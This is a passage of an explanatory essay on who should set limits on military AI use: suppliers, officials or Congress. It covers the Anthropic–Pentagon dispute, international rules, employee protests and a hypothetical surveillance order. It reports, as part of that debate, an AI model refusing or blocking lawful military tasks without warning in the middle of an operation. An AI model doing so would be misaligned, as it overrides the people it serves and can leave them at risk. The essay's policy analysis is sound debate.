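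Within Israel, the main checks are military lawyers, a parliamentary committee that meets in secret, and the courts. Most of the people on those recordings can't vote for that parliament and had to rely on insiders talking to reporters.

### Does a domestic supplier solve the problem?

Relying on a domestic supplier protects a country from a foreign cut-off, but it doesn't reveal what the military does with the model. It may even remove an outside check on that use. Microsoft has customers worldwide and would have lost relatively little by giving up some Israeli business. A domestic company that depends on its own government for contracts and prestige would find it much harder to refuse that government.

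A model that a military builds for itself has no outside supplier. The Guardian and its partners reported in March 2025 that Israel's Unit 8200 was developing a language model trained on intercepted Palestinian conversations. If the unit runs the model on its own computers, no company can withdraw it over a breach of its terms of service. Companies have similarly little control over the open-weight models that China's military runs on isolated networks.

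Domestic suppliers are easier to oversee in some ways. A French parliamentary committee can summon Mistral's executives far more easily than Palantir's, and French courts can order Mistral to produce documents. Mistral's staff could also report misuse to French authorities without dealing with another country's secrecy laws. These advantages help only if someone at the company can see how the military uses the model.

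Foreign control over a military's access to AI is also an unreliable check on how it uses that AI. Microsoft acted after three years, in response to a leak, and the Commerce Department cut off Europeans for reasons unrelated to their conduct. France could reasonably give up this check if it gave an independent body access to its military's prompt logs, but it hasn't announced any such arrangement.

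### What international rules cover

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Mistral therefore has to comply with the act for its ordinary chatbot but not for a version it adapts solely for French forces. If the police later used that version to investigate ordinary crime, the act would apply to it.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, does not cover national defence. It also lets governments exempt work that protects national security, provided they respect international law and democratic institutions. These exceptions made it easier for Britain, Israel, the United States and the EU to sign the convention on the first day.

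Older human rights law goes further. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's earlier system of bulk interception had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body approved the warrants. The court requires safeguards when agencies search and examine messages as well as when they collect them, so its rulings are better suited than most American law to cases where an agency uses an AI model to search a database it already has. The court's judgments bind Britain and France, but not Israel or the United States.

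Article 36 of the 1977 first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. Britain and France have joined the protocol. Israel and the United States haven't, though the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy. Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends to decision support, such as a model that recommends buildings to bomb. It is also unclear how much a supplier can change a model before it needs a new review. Governments carry out these reviews themselves and don't have to publish them.

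Voluntary declarations deal with military AI more directly. A 2023 US declaration, which 58 countries had endorsed by late 2024, calls for legal reviews, testing and oversight by senior officials. In February 2026, a summit in A Coruña, Spain, produced a newer set of principles that are not legally binding. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed them, including Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine. The United States and China declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

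## Who should set the limits: the government, the supplier or the legislature?

Congress should set the most important limits on military AI, especially on its use against Americans, because it can pass binding rules in public and voters can replace its members. So far it has passed very few. People disagree about whether the officials who give the orders or the companies that sell the models should set limits where Congress hasn't yet. Others think AI companies shouldn't supply armed forces at all.

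### A lawful order that many people would hate

In a hypothetical case, a foreign spy service is recruiting people who live near American military bases. The Pentagon buys a year of phone location records, browsing histories and financial data on the 2 million adults who live near ten large bases. An official orders an analyst to have a language model estimate how easily a foreign agent could bribe or blackmail each of them, based on signs such as debts, affairs and visits to psychiatrists. The model will also write a profile of each of the 20,000 people it rates most vulnerable.

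Here we assume that the order is lawful. The threat is real, counterintelligence is part of the Pentagon's job, the data was for sale, and the order doesn't target anyone for their opinions. (In reality, no court has settled whether agencies may buy such data without a warrant.) Many people would still be appalled to learn that the military had a file on their marriage because they live near an air base.

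### Leaving it to accountable officials

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, thinks elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should set the limits. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), he objected to letting any company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". He also said the Pentagon wants guardrails, as long as they are "tuned for military applications".

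Michael's practical objection is that nobody can list every exception in advance. According to an Associated Press story in The Republic, he said he spent three months putting scenarios to Anthropic, such as a Chinese hypersonic missile and a swarm of drones, and that the company offered an exception for each one. He concluded that this couldn't work because he couldn't predict what the military would use AI for over the next 20 years. He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic wanted to judge for itself any case its terms didn't cover.

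This is only Michael's account of the talks, but the problem he describes is real. Anthropic's ordinary usage policy forbids tracking people's locations without their consent, including for "battlefield management applications", which would rule out much of what an army does. Anthropic had already relaxed the policy for its government version, but only the company could make such changes.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, makes the same case more bluntly. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, his colleague O'Neill (2026) argues that operational control can't rest with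 a "private permission structure".

This is a strong argument for leaving command of an operation to the government. An officer in the middle of an attack can't stop to ask Anthropic for permission, and voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive.

The argument is weaker for the order about the bases' neighbours. Voters can't punish officials for a programme they have never heard of, and the inspectors and committees with access to secret records would probably learn of it only from a complaint or a leak. The "robust set of laws about surveillance" that Michael said had been through the democratic process largely doesn't cover purchases from data brokers. The order is lawful mainly because Congress never dealt with the question, not because Congress approved it.

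Congress didn't write the "any lawful use" clause either. Hegseth required it in his January strategy, which assigned Michael's own office to put it into contracts, Defense One reported. For more than thirty years, Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products where practicable, usually on commercial terms, according to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). The Pentagon doesn't have to accept every term a supplier offers, but a supplier doesn't usurp Congress's role by proposing terms.

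If officials alone decide, the order goes ahead unless one of them objects. A careful commander might well cancel it, but the next commander could revive it without telling anyone outside the department.

### Letting a supplier refuse

Anthropic doesn't claim a right to approve operations. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the company's two exceptions concern only "high-level usage areas".

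In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for his two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. He allowed that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He offered to help the Pentagon make the models reliable enough for them, but wrote that it had not accepted. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on the grounds of democratic values.

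Anthropic's engineers know better than almost anyone how often Claude makes mistakes, so the company has a good claim to refuse work that Claude can't do safely. But its engineers have no special knowledge of how much privacy Americans should give up for security.

Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the Washington case and one supported the government, according to the list in the D.C. Circuit's opinion. Anthropic's supporters included Catholic theologians, a free-market taxpayers' group and 149 former judges. The number of briefs is a poor guide to the merits, and Anthropic lost. The range of supporters is more informative, because several defended a narrower principle than Anthropic's two limits, namely that a company should be able to turn down a contract term without being punished for it.

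The former judges wrote that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic", KVIA reported. In the San Francisco case, 22 former military leaders, including past secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, called Hegseth's action "retribution". They also warned that sudden uncertainty about such a widely used tool could put soldiers at risk, according to Newsday.

More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, defended the limits themselves. They argued that a company's own limits are a safeguard while no public law covers these uses, Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*.

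Nobody elected these companies, though. Another chief executive might refuse to let the Pentagon use a model to help defend Taiwan, and anyone who supports Anthropic's right to refuse would have to accept that refusal too. OpenAI's Sam Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). OpenAI had just taken the contract that Anthropic lost, but Altman's point doesn't depend on his motives.

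The Pentagon's most serious worry is a refusal in the middle of an operation. After the raid in Venezuela, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in it. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. Michael recalled wondering what would happen in the next such fight if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" and left troops at risk (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*).

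According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, the two exceptions had not affected any government mission that the company knew of. Restrictions in the model itself had blocked the tasks that the appeals court cited.

A dispute over a contract term usually gives a commander time to find another supplier, but a model trained to refuse certain work can do so without warning. A supplier that wants to rule out certain work should therefore do so before the military depends on its model, and should help the military test the model for unexpected refusals. Amodei offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost while the Pentagon switched. That would make ending the contract much safer, but it wouldn't prevent an unexpected refusal.

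A refusal also achieves little if a competitor accepts, as OpenAI did the same day. Michael said he wanted all the suppliers on "the same exact terms". Such arrangements weaken each company's own policy, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai.

Anthropic's ban seems to cover the order about the bases' neighbours, since Amodei's own example of the danger is AI that assembles purchased records into a picture of a person's life. An official could reply that the order is counterintelligence, which Amodei says he supports. But the official wouldn't need to persuade Anthropic, because the company couldn't see the classified network and the analyst could switch models. OpenAI's amended contract seems to forbid the order too, but Google's weaker wording might allow it, and the military can run an open-weight model without asking anyone.

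### Waiting for Congress

People on both sides of the dispute appeal to Congress. Deseret News (2026) reported that Amodei thinks the right long-term answer should come from Congress, and he made the same case in a CBS interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). Michael also bases his argument about democracy on the laws Congress has passed.

In a statement about a brief by human rights groups, the Abolitionist Law Center (2026) argues that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon may decide for itself what counts as lawful use of AI in targeting. It also warns that Anthropic's officers and US officials could be prosecuted over how the military has used Claude. The Internet Governance Project (2026) wants rules that don't leave principled companies to stand alone.

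Despite this agreement, Michael and Amodei differ on what should happen in the meantime. Michael thinks the military may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, while Amodei thinks a company may hold back where the law hasn't caught up with the technology.

Congress may take a long time to legislate. The two chambers are still divided over this year's defence bill, while suppliers release new models every few months. But Congress doesn't have to keep up with each model. A law against profiling Americans from purchased data without a judge's approval could last for decades, whatever software is used, whereas a law about large language models could soon be out of date.

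Secrecy is a harder problem, because most members of Congress don't know what the military does with these models and would be writing rules for systems they have never seen. They could put detailed limits in a classified annex, as they already do with parts of their intelligence bills, but then the public couldn't judge those limits. Some secrecy is reasonable for targeting, since an enemy that knew exactly which signs made a model reject a target could fake them. But publishing a rule that requires a judge's approval to profile Americans would help an enemy very little.

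Under this approach, Congress would vote on whether the military may score people who live near its bases. It might ban the practice, require a court order or allow it, and a frightened majority could well allow it after an attack. Voters would at least know what their representatives had chosen. But if an order to score residents came this month, no such law would be in force to stop it.

### Refusing to supply armed forces at all

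The case for staying out of military work altogether starts from the fact that a company can't confine a general-purpose model to harmless tasks on a network it can't see. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, made a version of this argument in April 2026. They wrote that "trust us" would be the only guardrail against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But the request described in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) was to refuse classified work, which would still leave room for other defence projects.

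A complete refusal has some advantages over a partial one. It needs no agreed definition of mass surveillance, and the military never comes to depend on a supplier that might object later. It also avoids the complaint about a private veto, since Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business.

Employees protested for much of the year without changing their managers' minds. By early March, nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse government requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal. She objected to the deal's terms but still thought AI had an important role in national security.

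News of Google's classified agreement broke a day after Bloomberg reported the April letter. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to stop the agreement from inside the company. He writes that senior managers had insisted Google wouldn't give in, and that nobody evaluated the framework he proposed instead. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over the company's current military contracts, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). The BBC spoke to several others who had left or were leaving, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

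Some of those who stayed are trying to form a union. On 12 November two British unions asked a government arbitration body to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot at Google DeepMind, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The company replied that it had acted in good faith from the outset. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the union would represent about 1,200 people in London. Its organisers want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. The Israeli military's use of the company's technology prompted much of the campaign.

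A recognised union would give staff more leverage than a petition. But British law generally requires employers to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so staff would still have to persuade Google to discuss military work. Even if they won a personal right to refuse such work, Google could give it to someone else.

Other companies could also take the work. After Google left Project Maven, Amazon and Microsoft took over the analysis of drone footage, as Nolan recounts. The Pentagon now has several capable suppliers, so another would probably replace a company that left, and the replacement may be less careful. That alone doesn't make it right to take the work, because the same reasoning would justify selling almost anything. But a company that stays out also gives up protective work, such as finding flaws in military networks or checking that target lists don't include schools. Amodei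 also argues in his January essay that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves against autocracies that have it.

If one company stayed out, the order about the bases' neighbours would go ahead with another company's model. If every company stayed out and the military had no open-weight model, analysts would have to read the files. At 20 minutes per neighbour, the work would take about 350 analysts a year. The Pentagon could afford that, but any of the analysts might object or talk to a reporter.

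### Where the positions really part

Much of the argument depends on whether existing law is adequate. If the law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans, a supplier's ban should barely restrict the Pentagon. Microsoft took roughly this view in its brief for Anthropic, which called opposition to such surveillance "consistent with the law". The Pentagon could agree with the ban and still object to a company deciding what counts as mass surveillance. But Pentagon agencies have bought Americans' location data without warrants, which supports Amodei's claim that the law has fallen behind. Michael has a better case on autonomous weapons because a Pentagon directive already covers them, although the Pentagon can rewrite that directive.

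Anthropic and its critics agree that a company may decline a contract and that it shouldn't run military operations. They disagree about whether a usage limit is more like declining a contract or running operations. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the appeals court that Anthropic was effectively demanding "an operational veto" and might have built in restrictions that the government didn't know about, Bloomberg Government reported. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that the company couldn't alter its tools without the military's permission, and that the Pentagon could choose not to buy them.

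A good test of a supplier's limit is how much power it leaves the supplier after delivery. Setting a written limit that both sides know about before they sign is close to declining part of a job, while changing a filter during a war is much closer to controlling an operation. By this test OpenAI, whose terms the Pentagon accepted, says it keeps more control than Anthropic ever had. A limit that did no harm in a pilot project may also become dangerous once thousands of people rely on the model, which is a good reason to renegotiate or change suppliers.

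Anthropic's supporters also argue that punishing one supplier for refusing makes government work riskier for all of them. In a brief quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law, former national security officials accept that the Pentagon may prefer a different product, but argue that it may not punish Anthropic for its beliefs about the dangers of its own product. In TechNet's brief, trade associations warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk. They added that some contractors can't readily tell which lines of their code Claude helped to write, and so struggle to know whether they are complying with the exclusion.

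There is little sign so far of large suppliers leaving. At least seven companies made agreements for classified networks in May, two months after the designation. Smaller firms may have been put off, but a company that quietly decides not to bid leaves no public record. Punishing one supplier could also make others more compliant. Michael said in March that Google, OpenAI and xAI had all agreed to "all lawful use". They also had commercial reasons to agree, and no public evidence shows how much Anthropic's treatment influenced them.
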